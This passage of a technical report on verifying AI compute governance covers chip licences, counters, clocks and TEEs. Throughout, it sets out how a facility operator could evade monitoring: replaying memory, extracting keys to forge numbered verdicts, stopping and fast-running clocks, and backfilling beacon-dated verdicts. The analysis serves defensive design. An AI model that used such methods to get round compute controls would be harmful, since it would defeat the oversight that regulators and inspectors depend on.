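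The tests also showed that RPMC counters from all three manufacturers return to zero after reaching their highest value. Reaching it took about four weeks on a Winbond chip and six on the others, well within a 90-day interval. Macronix dismissed the problem because reaching the highest value would take about 680 years at the minimum interval between updates. An operator would also need the counter's key to raise it so quickly. A treaty device could avoid the problem by stopping at the highest value, as the eMMC standard already requires.

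### A licence that counts clock cycles

Petrie's 2024 design uses stored numbers to control a chip rather than to report on it. Under this scheme, known as offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The regulator signs each licence, which contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

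When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a new licence and makes four checks:

1. The licence is for this chip.
2. Its number is higher than that of any licence used before.
3. The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip stores the licence's number, adds the cycles to the allowance and begins work. It subtracts cycles as it runs and halts at zero. Any remaining allowance is lost when the power goes off.

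The second check does not protect the chip if the owner can restore an earlier copy of the memory that holds the last licence number. Petrie notes that signing this record would stop the owner from simply editing it, but not from putting back an old copy. He would therefore store it in spare fuse bits, as chips already do with the number of the oldest firmware they accept. If a chip has 100 spare bits and a life of five years, each licence must cover about 18 days. With 30 bits, each must cover two months, so the regulator has fewer chances to withhold one.

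For chips without suitable memory, Petrie also has a fallback that replaces the counter with a nonce. Each time the chip starts, it sends out a request containing random data, and it begins work only after the regulator has signed that request.

An allowance of cycles limits use rather than time. A chip that stands idle for a month uses none of its allowance, so its owner can save licences for a period when the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require a signed report that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. He estimated that a firmware update could add the system to existing chips within a year, and inferred from public documents that NVIDIA's H100 has the necessary protections. The documents do not specify how much protected memory the H100 has free. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the design but expects them to be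 difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

### An off-switch with thousands of locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardware that would be much harder to bypass. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100.

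Every block powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one, and the block halts the operation it controls when the allowance reaches zero. A licence from an earlier round contains the wrong nonce and has no effect.

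Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier licence at about 10^−25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. The quantities he lists multiply to 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance ten times smaller. The blocks hold no secrets, because checking a signature takes only the authorizer's public key. A guarantee processor that issues verdicts lacks this advantage because it needs a private key to sign them.

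The nonces are only as good as the block's random number generator, and Petrie concedes that such generators are difficult to verify. He proposes giving some blocks a counter instead. These blocks would form each nonce from their own identity and the number of licences used so far, and record each licence in an antifuse, a permanent link created by a high voltage. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuse bits. The resulting nonces are predictable, which would ruin an inspector's challenge, but here the owner gains little by predicting them because only the authorizer can produce the licence. The high voltage comes from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable it. The counter would then not advance, and an old licence could work again.

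### When a counter is better than a nonce

The main drawback of nonces for an air-gapped facility is the round trip. Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance whenever the power goes off, so with nonces every restart would require new licences from outside. With 485 interruptions in 90 days, the staff would need a courier more than five times a day on average. The facility can store numbered licences, so inspectors could leave a 90-day supply, plus some extra for restarts. Whether a chip should stop at all without a licence is a separate policy question.

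A counter is also better than a nonce at revealing omissions. An inspector who issues a nonce on day 90 learns that the answer is new, but not whether the processor's memory lost a verdict on day 52. If each verdict is numbered, a missing number reveals the loss. However, the inspector then has to trust memory that the operator has had for three months.

A nonce needs no such memory in the chip, because the Verifier keeps the list of used values itself. It also establishes the earliest date the answer could have been produced, which a counter does not. Nonces are therefore the better choice for a chip whose storage the operator could restore to an earlier state, provided that messages can cross the boundary often enough. If a chip fails and the operator replaces it, nonces work with the new chip as soon as the new chip's key is in the register. With a counter, which belongs to one machine,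 the inspector would have to record where the old series ended and the new one began.

Repairs can also break the link between a counter and its processor. When the RPMC flash chip failed in a laptop they were testing, Werling and colleagues could not replace it, because the processor accepted only the old chip's key. The manufacturer offered to replace the whole main board. At a site with thousands of chips, each such repair would give the operator an excuse to start a new series.

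### Attacks on server processors in 2025 and 2026

Counters and nonces rely on the processor that signs the answer. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs in server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its main memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always yields the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values, and an old ciphertext is still valid if an attacker puts it back.

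Battering RAM matters for counters mainly because it can replay encrypted memory. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying their device redirects protected addresses, allowing "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". If a guarantee processor kept a working copy of its counter in such memory, the operator could restore an earlier value while the processor was running. The processor would then use the old value even though the permanent counter was still correct.

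The table includes one later attack, which needs no circuit board.

| Attack | Processors | Result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Replayed encrypted memory, read data protected by SGX and broke SEV's attestation | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted an attestation key | Under $1,000 |
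| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys on Intel and a program's signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
| Attack on EPYC Milan (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Extracted the secret seed behind a chip's attestation key | Software only |

KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, reports the device's price and says the attack leaves no trace. The team told SecurityWeek that an attacker needs only brief access to the machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap researchers used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they obtained the key within 45 minutes. They told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

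In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory, using equipment far cheaper than the roughly $170,000 that earlier work had cited for intercepting memory traffic. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's own attestation system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they wanted. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA confidential-computing report as their own. They did not need the NVIDIA chip's key, because the false Intel report was enough to hide where the AI chip was.

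*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, which exploits flaws in the processor's firmware decryption and in the circuits that control access to its fuses. An operator might carry out such an attack without opening an enclosure or touching the memory, so seals on the case would offer no protection.

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside the scope of these products' protection. In its reply on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel states that its memory encryption does not protect against replay by attackers with physical access. It does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, but it recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position on DDR5 systems in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD also rules out a fix in *Compromising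 Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has nevertheless begun to protect against some physical attacks, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to its technology.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in current processors with an update. The researchers trace the weakness to a trade-off Intel made when it moved SGX from PCs to servers and raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The PC version was safer because its encryption changed with every write.

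*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centers are less exposed because an attacker must first reach them, but at a classified military site the guards work for the Prover. The attacks show that designers should not build a guarantee processor from an ordinary server TEE. The processor would need to keep its key and counter inside the chip, away from external memory. The attacks do not show that a flexHEG device would fail, because nobody has built one and its enclosure is meant to erase the key when somebody opens it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend rigorous tests of existing TEEs and counters before any use in AI governance, since their designers had weaker attackers in mind.

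### Numbers from a stolen key

An operator who has extracted chip 4,217's signing key can sign verdicts on an ordinary computer, without the processor that contains the counter. The operator can sign verdicts 1,001 to 1,090 in one evening and then answer the inspector's nonce with a counter value of 1,090. The series will have no gaps or repeats, even if the real counter stopped at 1,039 or never moved.

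An inspector could discover the forgery by finding a genuine verdict with the same number as a forged one and a different result. But the operator decides which verdicts to hand over. Reading the genuine processor's counter would also reveal the theft if its value differed from the forged count, so the operator would hide that processor or keep the two counts matching.

If extracting the key from each guarantee processor took 45 minutes, as it did for the server in the WireTap attack, one workbench running day and night would need 64 days for the 2,048 chips of a training run like DeepSeek's. Three workbenches would need about three weeks. A purpose-built enclosure should make the work much slower, but the operator has 90 days and can hire more people.

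Verdicts the inspectors took home before the theft are still good evidence, because the operator cannot alter those copies. Every verdict still inside the facility at the time of the theft becomes doubtful, even if the real processor had already signed it, because a forgery with the same number would pass the same test. Replacing the signing key regularly and erasing the old one would reduce the number of doubtful verdicts. If inspectors discover a theft but cannot date it, they cannot rely on any verdict collected since they last had good reason to believe the key was safe.

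## Clocks on the chip, their drift and tampering with them

A counter gives the order of chip 4,217's verdicts but not their dates. To date them, the guarantee processor needs a clock that runs through the 90 days between inspections. The difficulty is protecting the clock from the operator, who has it for all 90 days and may want it to show the wrong time. Making it accurate enough is easy, since daily verdicts don't need to be dated to the second.

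### From vibrations to a date

An electronic clock consists of an oscillator, which produces a regular electrical signal, and a counter, which adds one for every cycle. The oscillator is often a quartz crystal, which vibrates at a steady rate when a circuit drives it. A common watch crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second, so its counter rises by about 255 billion in 90 days.

Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, explain that such a counter starts at an arbitrary moment, when the device powers up. Software turns the count into a date with this calculation:

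date = starting date + count ÷ frequency

At an air-gapped site, the manufacturer or an inspector has to supply the starting date once, and the processor has to store it. An operator can falsify the calculated time by changing the starting date, the count or the frequency.

If the power fails, the oscillator and its count stop, and when the power returns, the processor has no record of how long it was off. A small battery can keep the clock running during the outage. A clock circuit that draws one microampere uses about 2.2 milliampere-hours in 90 days, roughly a hundredth of a coin cell's capacity.

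Temperature changes a clock crystal's frequency. The small crystals in watches run fastest near 25°C. Away from that temperature, they slow down by roughly 0.035 parts per million (ppm) times the square of the difference in degrees Celsius. A crystal at 45°C therefore runs about 14 ppm slow, and one at 65°C, next to a hot AI chip, runs about 56 ppm slow. A crystal's frequency also shifts slightly from year to year as it ages.

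### How far an honest clock drifts

The error of a clock after a time t is approximately

E(t) = E₀ + R × t + ½ × A × t²

E₀ is the initial error, R is the error in the clock's rate, and A is how fast ageing changes that rate. One ppm is a microsecond per second, or about 0.09 seconds a day.

Suppose chip 4,217's clock is exactly right when the inspectors leave and then runs 20 ppm slow. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it loses about 156 seconds. At 1 ppm, it would lose about 8 seconds. If ageing changes the clock's rate by 1 ppm per year, this adds only about a second of error in the first 90 days, but the added error grows with the square of the time. After five years without a correction, it would be about six and a half minutes.

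Better oscillators reduce the rate error in different ways. The rates in the table are approximate round figures for each type, not the specifications of particular products.

| Oscillator | How it limits drift | Assumed rate error | Error after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | No correction | 20 ppm | 156 seconds |
| Temperature-compensated quartz | A circuit measures the temperature and corrects the frequency | 1 ppm | 8 seconds |
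| Oven-controlled quartz | A heater keeps the crystal at a constant temperature | 0.01 ppm | 0.08 seconds |
| Chip-scale atomic clock | Atoms supply a reference frequency that steers the quartz | 0.001 ppm | 0.008 seconds |

Nasrullah and Anwar are much more pessimistic. They write that low-end systems with cheap crystals may drift by several minutes a day, and systems with oven-controlled crystals by a few seconds. Three minutes a day is about 2,100 ppm, a hundred times the table's figure for ordinary quartz. Even at that rate, the error after 90 days would be four and a half hours, well short of a day.

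Ordinary quartz is good enough for daily verdicts. If the operator could exploit the full 156 seconds on each of the 10,000 chips, the unrecorded work would total 18 chip-days, while a training run like DeepSeek's takes 114,688 chip-days. An atomic clock would shrink this margin, but it would not stop an operator who can interfere with the device.

### A clock that stops and catches up

On the morning of day 52, the operator stops the guarantee processor's clock and disconnects the processor from the AI chip. The chip trains a forbidden model for 24 hours. The operator then reconnects the processor and restarts the clock, which resumes where it stopped. The dates and numbers of the verdicts show no gap.

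If the operator does nothing else, the inspector will find on day 90 that the clock is a day behind. Over the 90 days it will have run slow by an average of about 11,100 ppm, roughly 550 times the crystal's 20 ppm tolerance, so the operator could not blame the error on crystal drift.

But the operator has 38 days to correct the error before the inspector arrives. If the clock runs 2.6 percent fast until then, it will be right again on day 90. The processor will have issued all 90 verdicts in the right order, though each one after the stop will cover about 23.4 real hours instead of 24. An inspector who only compares the clock with a watch will find nothing wrong.

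The same method works for longer gaps. Suppose the operator stops the clock from day 40 through day 60 and then runs it at double speed for 21 days. In those 21 days, the processor issues 42 verdicts, dated from day 40 through day 81, all based on harmless work. The clock is then correct again, more than a week before the visit.

The operator can make up for a longer stop if the clock can run faster without the device detecting it. If the clock can gain a fraction r of real time, the longest stop the operator can make up for within a period T is r × T ÷ (1 + r).

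| How much the clock can gain | Longest stop that the operator can make up in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 20 ppm | 2.6 minutes |
| 1 percent | 21 hours |
| 32.5 percent | 22 days |
| 100 percent (double speed) | 45 days |

A device that detects a rate error of 1 percent between visits is therefore much more useful than one with an excellent oscillator but no such check. The operator could also skip the gradual catch-up and set the clock forward, if the device allows it.

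### Time travel, warping and uncertainty

Nasrullah and Anwar give four properties of a sound clock. It always moves forward, it runs at a constant rate, it runs at the same rate as a reference clock, and it counts from the same starting date as the reference. They divide attacks into three types by which of these properties each attack violates. The last column of the table applies these types to an air-gapped facility.

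| Attack | Effect on the clock | One way to cause it | Possible use to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time travel | It jumps forward or back | Change an offset that the processor adds to its counter | Backfill verdicts under past dates |
| Time warping | It runs too fast or too slow | Heat the crystal, or change a frequency without correcting the software | Catch up after a stop |
| Increased uncertainty | Its readings become less precise | Disturb the supply voltage while software updates the time | Explain away a wrong date |

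One of their examples of time travel resembles backfilling. A party to an electronic contract sets its device's clock back to before the other side added an unwelcome clause, signs, and later claims never to have accepted that clause. Modern processors prevent software from writing to the main time counter. But Intel and ARM processors also have a writable offset register, meant for running several operating systems on one machine, and privileged software can misuse it to shift the time. On Intel processors designed before 2011, privileged software can also change the main counter.

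An attacker can also warp time in software. Many processors change their frequency to save energy, and an attacker with enough privileges can change it without notifying the timekeeping software, which then divides the count by the wrong frequency. Counters with a fixed frequency, common in current processors, prevent this attack.

A physical attack leaves no trace in software. Nasrullah and Anwar cite experiments in which a laser aimed at a crystal changed its frequency, apparently by heating it. The experimenters used the effect to extract cryptographic keys. Nasrullah and Anwar infer that someone could falsify a clock the same way, but by the rule for watch crystals given above, slowing it by 1.1 percent would take a temperature more than 500 degrees above normal. The rule would no longer hold at that temperature, and the circuit would be destroyed. An operator who wanted the clock to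 run at double speed would instead replace the crystal with a signal generator, which can produce any frequency the circuit accepts.

Increased clock uncertainty matters less here than in Nasrullah and Anwar's examples, such as databases that order transactions by the millisecond, because a clock reliable only to the second is good enough for a verdict that covers a whole day. However, an operator could still use a history of erratic readings to excuse a more important error.

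### The clock in a TPM

The trusted platform module (TPM) has a clock as well as counters. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a reference page for programmers, lists four values in each reading: the clock, a count of resets, a count of restarts and a yes-or-no flag named "safe". According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*, the manual for a program that reads these values, the clock shows how many milliseconds the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it. The clock therefore doesn't advance while the TPM is off.

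The reset count shows that such a pause happened but not how long it lasted. A TPM saves its clock to permanent memory only at intervals, so after a sudden power failure it may resume from an older value and repeat times it has already reported. The "safe" flag warns of this possibility. The copy of the TPM reference code in Android's source repository sets the flag to "no" at startup unless the previous shutdown was orderly.

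The Trusted Computing Group (2014), the industry body that maintains the TPM standard, published code for a command that sets the clock and rejects any value below the current one. An operator could use this command to jump the clock forward after a pause, but not to turn it back. The group has since revised the standard several times, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* dates the current version to March 2026.

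A TPM's owner can also set its clock to run up to 32.5 percent faster or slower than real time (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*). This is about 29 times the 1.1 percent needed to lose one day in 90. An operator could leave the TPM without power for 22 days, run its clock at the highest rate for the other 68, and still show the inspector a total of 90 days.

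The only trace would be one extra reset. Inspectors could look for it by comparing reset counts across all the chips. If each of the roughly 485 interruptions expected between inspections restarted a single chip, about 5 percent of the 10,000 chips would have an innocent reset, and another 2,048 resets would stand out. But if the operator restarted the whole site once for maintenance, every chip would show a reset, and inspectors could not use the counts to detect tampering.

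### Time inside a TEE

On Intel processors, the outside clock that a TEE program reads is usually the time-stamp counter (TSC), which counts up at a fixed rate of a few billion ticks per second. Intel's SGX also once had a trusted-time function, but Bettinger and colleagues report that it has been obsolete since 2020. The table compares the time sources described in their paper and in Nasrullah and Anwar's. Several rows mention a hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one machine.

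| Environment | Source of time | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, first generation | TSC, read through the operating system | None | The operating system can return any value |
| Intel SGX, second generation | TSC, read directly | The operating system cannot change the value while the protected program runs | It can interrupt the program, and a hypervisor can shift or rescale the counter |
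| T3E, an addition to SGX | TPM clock | The program may use each reading only a limited number of times | The TPM's owner can change its rate |
| Intel TDX | A virtual TSC | If the hypervisor shifts the counter, the machine reports an error | The protected area includes a whole operating system, which is hard to audit |
| AMD SEV-SNP with SecureTSC | A TSC for each protected system | Changes made elsewhere do not affect it | The same |
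| ARM TrustZone | A secure counter and timer | The ordinary operating system cannot reach them | Flaws in the protected software |

T3E needs its limit on use because the operating system carries the messages between the TPM and the program, and if it delays them, the program works with an old time. During such a delay, the limit soon forces the program to stop and wait, and its users may notice the slowdown. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the right limit depends on the program, its workload and the hardware, so a designer can easily set it too high or too low.

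Nasrullah and Anwar counted 50 known vulnerabilities between 2018 and 2023 in OP-TEE, a widely used TrustZone system for running protected software, and classed seven as critical. They counted 22 in NVIDIA's software for its Tegra chips, 17 of them critical.

All these protections are meant to stop hostile software. The crystal is normally a separate part outside the processor, where the owner of the circuit board can replace it. None of the sources in the table would be reliable on its own in a building the Prover controls.

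### What flexHEG requires

Proposals for the guarantee processor include a better clock. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, calls for a real-time clock that is covered by the tamper detection and resists attacks aimed at clocks. It also requires a power source that works offline, such as a battery, and a safe response if that source fails. Petrie and Aarne likewise say the processor needs "a reliable real-time clock" for rules that depend on time. Neither document specifies a type of oscillator or a maximum error.

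Petrie and Aarne suggest that engineers might be able to reprogram processors already present on AI accelerators instead of building a new one from scratch. They cite reports that each NVIDIA chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors, one of which can reach the whole chip. Other candidates are the network controller and the module that manages the server. Petrie and Aarne warn that reusing existing parts may mean giving up some of the requirements. Giving up the clock requirement would be a serious loss, because a reused processor that gets its clock signal from an unprotected crystal on the circuit board would have the same weakness as the TEEs.

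### The attack on Triad

Several machines can also keep time together, as they can keep a counter. Triad, a design from 2023, does this with SGX programs on different servers. Each program follows its own processor's TSC. When the operating system interrupts a program, somebody could change the TSC before the program resumes, so the program discards its time and requests the time from the other programs. If none of them has a valid time, it requests the time from a time authority, a trusted server outside the group.

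A program has to measure how many ticks its counter makes per second before it can use the counter. It sends the time authority some messages to answer immediately and others to answer after one second, and counts the ticks until each answer arrives. The difference between the two counts should be the number of ticks in a second, because the network delay affects both and cancels out. This works only if nobody delays one kind of answer more than the other.

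Triad's code is not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote a new version from its published description. They ran three Triad programs and the time authority on one 32-core server and attacked one of the three programs. The messages were encrypted, but an attacker can tell the two kinds of message apart by how long the answers take.

The counter ran at 2,900 million ticks a second. When the researchers added 100 milliseconds to the answers that were due after one second, the program counted about 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second. It estimated the counter's rate at 3,191 million ticks a second, and its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second. When they delayed the immediate answers instead, it estimated 2,610 million, and its clock gained 113 milliseconds every second. Over 90 days, the slow clock would fall about eight days behind and the fast one would get about ten days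 ahead, without anyone touching the hardware.

A fast clock also affected the other two programs. After an interruption, a Triad program accepts another member's time if it is later than its own, so that its clock never goes back. As a result, the whole group follows its fastest clock. In the test, the two unattacked programs had few interruptions for the first 104 seconds and kept reasonable time. When the researchers then made the interruptions frequent, both programs began to request the time from the attacked one, and their clocks immediately jumped forward by about 35 milliseconds. They jumped again after later interruptions. A slow clock did not affect the other programs in this way.

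Triad was inaccurate even without an attack. The programs drifted by about 110 ppm in one run, and one drifted by 210 ppm in another. At 110 ppm, the error after 90 days would be 14 minutes, more than five times that of a 20 ppm crystal. Bettinger and colleagues blame the short calibration, which lasts about a second. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, measures drift over periods from 16 seconds to 36 hours and allows 15 ppm.

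### The TriHaRd repair

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement for Triad. The new protocol first measures the counter's frequency over a long period, for instance 100 seconds, so that a delay of 100 milliseconds distorts the result far less. Afterwards it allows only small corrections. The programs still compare clocks but no longer adopt one another's time.

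Three further rules limit what an attacker can do between comparisons:

- A program treats its time as doubtful after every interruption, and in any case after 1.5 seconds, until enough other members confirm it.
- Both sides must find that their clocks agree, so an attacker can't pass the check by delaying the answers to one of them.
- If the counter rises by more than 100 microseconds' worth of ticks during an interruption, the program raises an alarm.

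These rules have to resist a small version of the attack on day 52. The attacker lets a clock run slow and moves it forward to the correct time just before each check. With a check every 1.5 seconds and a largest permitted jump of 100 microseconds, the clock can lose at most about 67 ppm. In the test, the largest frequency error that escaped an alarm was close to this, at 0.2 MHz in 2,900 MHz, or 69 ppm, compared with 10 percent for Triad.

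The researchers tested TriHaRd on one server and on four rented virtual machines, with a simulated 30-millisecond round trip to the time authority. In the attack on a single server, the slowed clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, while a Triad clock under attack lost 93 milliseconds every second. The attacked program could provide a timestamp only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99.98 percent for the programs that weren't attacked. The researchers simulated the jumps inside the program's code rather than causing them from outside, so the test shows how well the rules work but not how easily a real attacker could cause the jumps.

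At an air-gapped facility, several of TriHaRd's assumptions would fail:

- **A time authority outside the group.** The programs need to contact it about once a minute. A server inside the facility would belong to the Prover, which could set it to any date.
- **An honest majority.** TriHaRd tolerates f dishonest machines among 2f + 1, or one in three. The operator controls the operating system of every machine on the site.
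- **An attacker who wants the service to keep running.** A commercial host would lose customers if its programs could not tell the time. The operator of a secret training run might welcome an interruption that explains a missing verdict.
- **An attack through software only.** The operator can replace the crystals.

Some of the design is useful without an outside server. Frequent checks limit how much error can build up unseen, and a fast clock can't throw off a device that only compares its own clock with others. An inspection alone is a poor check on a clock, because an attacker who can hide 100 microseconds in 1.5 seconds can use the same trick to hide weeks in 90 days.

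### Protecting the clock between visits

Designers could put several oscillators in each enclosure and have the guarantee processor compare them continually. Bettinger and colleagues measured how precise such a comparison can be. They counted how many times a processor could add one to a number while its timestamp counter (TSC) advanced by 15 million ticks, or about 5 milliseconds. The average over 10,000 runs was about 632,000, and all but two outliers lay within 10 of one another, a spread of 16 ppm. Such a test would need only a few milliseconds to detect a clock that runs 2.6 percent fast.

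The comparison is worthless if both signals come from the same crystal, because a replacement crystal would change them by the same factor. The oscillators must be independent, and preferably of different types, since heat would shift identical crystals by similar amounts. With only two oscillators, the processor can detect that one is wrong but not which, so a third is needed for it to go by the majority. Petrie and Aarne make a similar suggestion for the guarantee processor itself, with three processors from different manufacturers that vote when they disagree. If each had its own oscillator, the operator would have to alter at least two in the same way.

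All the oscillators need to be inside the tamper-proof enclosure. Nasrullah and Anwar note that existing laser detectors protect the processor and may miss an attack on a crystal outside it. They see more promise in extending a detector for irregularities in the clock signal. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and the speed of temperature changes, which cover most of the physical attacks described above. If the processor also stored the temperature readings, an inspector could calculate how much of a clock's drift was due to temperature.

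The best enclosures on sale have reached the highest level of FIPS 140, a US security standard, and Petrie and Aarne know of no public report of anyone breaking the current models. But they think a state could probably defeat these enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. To change the clocks of 2,048 chips, the operator would have to open 2,048 enclosures without leaving marks.

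The clock and the sensors both need backup power, because an operator could otherwise defeat them by switching them off. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery that keeps the sensors running when external power is lost. If the battery also fails, the processor should treat its date as unknown and record this in every verdict until an inspector supplies a new date. Without this rule, the operator could drain the battery and choose the date on which the clock resumed.

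The 10,000 processors could also check one another, as TriHaRd's programs do. Suppose each one compares its clock with ten others every day and includes the differences in its verdict. It sends a message at time T1 on its own clock. The other processor receives it at T2 and answers at T3, both on that processor's clock, and the answer arrives at T4 on the first clock. The difference between the clocks is then

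difference = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) ÷ 2

The facility's staff run the network and could delay a message in one direction, which would make the result wrong by half the delay. If processors reject answers that take more than a second, the error is at most half a second. To disguise a clock that is a day behind, the staff would have to delay a message by two days.

This arrangement also needs an honest majority, but of enclosures rather than operating systems. If the operator had tampered with 2,048 of the 10,000 and each processor chose its ten partners at random, the chance that all ten had been tampered with would be about one in eight million. The operator could instead disconnect the tampered chips from the rest of the network, but their verdicts would then lack the comparisons, and the operator would have to explain why.

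### Comparison with the inspector's clock

At each visit, the inspector can compare the chip's clock with a reference that the operator has never had. An ordinary watch is accurate enough for this. With an error of 20 ppm, it gains or loses 12 seconds over a week-long trip, and the inspector can check the watch again at home.

The processor signs the inspector's nonce together with its current clock reading, which it must have taken between when the inspector sent the nonce and when the answer arrived. If staff carry the messages and the round trip takes five minutes, the inspector knows the clock's error only to within two and a half minutes either way, which is almost as much as a 20 ppm crystal drifts in 90 days. A cable from the inspector's own reader to the chip's case would reduce the uncertainty to less than a second.

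Repeated visits make the comparison stricter. Suppose chip 4,217's clock loses 120 seconds in the first 90 days, a rate error of about 15 ppm. At a similar temperature, it should lose about 120 seconds in the next 90 days. A loss of 150 seconds would still be within the 20 ppm tolerance, but it would be unusual for this chip, and the inspector could check the temperature record for a cause.

The inspector can subtract the clock's measured error when reading the verdicts, so nobody has to correct the clock. The device therefore needs no command for setting it, which removes the simplest way to move the clock backward or forward. The exception is a clock that has lost all power, for which the device could accept a new date only if the Verifier has signed it.

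The comparison still shows only the average rate since the last visit. If the operator has defeated the checks inside the enclosure, a clock that stopped on day 40 and caught up by day 81 will pass. A surprise visit on a random day would have a 47 percent chance of falling within the 42 days when the clock is wrong. If the operator can set the clock forward, it may be wrong only during the 21 days of the stop, and the chance falls to 23 percent. Even on one of those days, the inspectors would have to reach the chip before the staff corrected its clock, and the correction might take only minutes.

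## Dating a verdict with evidence from outside the chip

An operator can stop a chip's clock and later run it fast so that it shows the right time again before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors can avoid relying on that clock by tying each verdict to two events outside the facility, one before the signing and one after it.

Suppose an outside source publishes an unpredictable number R at noon on day 52. The guarantee processor includes R in its next verdict and signs it. The facility then sends a hash of the signed verdict to somebody abroad, who receives it at noon on day 53. The processor must have signed between these two events:

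publication of R < signing < arrival of the hash

R works like an inspector's nonce, so the verdict must have been signed after R was created. It must also have been signed before the receipt was issued, because nobody can receive the hash of a signature that does not exist yet. Both limits hold whatever date the chip's clock shows.

### Randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. NIST signs each value together with a hash of the one before, so it cannot quietly replace an old value. Staff at an air-gapped site could carry the day's value inside on paper, as 128 letters and digits.

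A beacon value is no use if the Prover can learn it early. If the facility belonged to the US government, the Verifier would have to consider that the same government runs NIST's beacon. The drand beacon reduces this risk because several companies and universities produce each value jointly, and a minority of them cannot work it out in advance. The facility could also hash values from several beacons together, and the Prover could not predict the result unless it could predict every value.

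The Prover may suspect a hidden message in any number from the Verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a coin-flip protocol. Each side draws a random number and shows the other only its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so neither side alone controls the result. In that design, the two sides prepare these numbers in bulk, because the numbers only have to be free of hidden messages. For dating, the Verifier must also keep its number secret until the assigned day, or the Prover could sign months of verdicts in advance.

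### Backfilling day 1 on day 89

A site that takes in a beacon value every day but releases nothing for 90 days can backfill verdicts for nearly the whole period. The operator disconnects the guarantee processors on day 1 and trains a forbidden model for 88 days, saving each day's beacon value. On day 89 it reconnects the processors, gives them the value for day 1, runs harmless work for a minute and collects the signed verdicts. It repeats this for each later day's value. Without a trusted clock, the processors treat each new value as the start of a new day, so the operator has 89 days of verdicts in about an hour and a half.

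Every verdict contains the right value and the counters show no gaps, but the verdict for day 1 was produced 88 days after the value for day 1.

If values arrive every p days and hashes leave every q days, the two bounds on an honest verdict's date are at most p + q days apart.

| Beacon values arrive | Hashes leave | Largest gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Every 90 days | 91 days |
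| Every hour | Every 90 days | 90 days and 1 hour |
| Every day | Every week | 8 days |
| Every day | Every day | 2 days |

More frequent beacon values hardly help while the hashes stay inside the facility. Very little data would have to leave, since one 32-byte hash can cover all 10,000 verdicts of a day, and 90 days of daily hashes come to 2,880 bytes.

The recipient must be someone the Prover does not control. If the hashes went to a server at the operator's own ministry, the ministry could record any arrival time it liked.

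### Trusted and linked timestamps

Companies already use outside parties to date contracts and software. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, a customer sends only the hash of a document to a time-stamping authority, which never sees the document itself. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result, called a timestamp token.

A token can date a signature from either side, depending on the order of the steps. IETF's *RFC 9921*, a specification from 2026, describes both orders for a common format of signed messages:

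- **Sign, then timestamp.** The authority timestamps the finished signature, so the signature is older than the token. An earlier draft, IETF's *TST Header* (2025), compares such a token to a countersignature by the authority.
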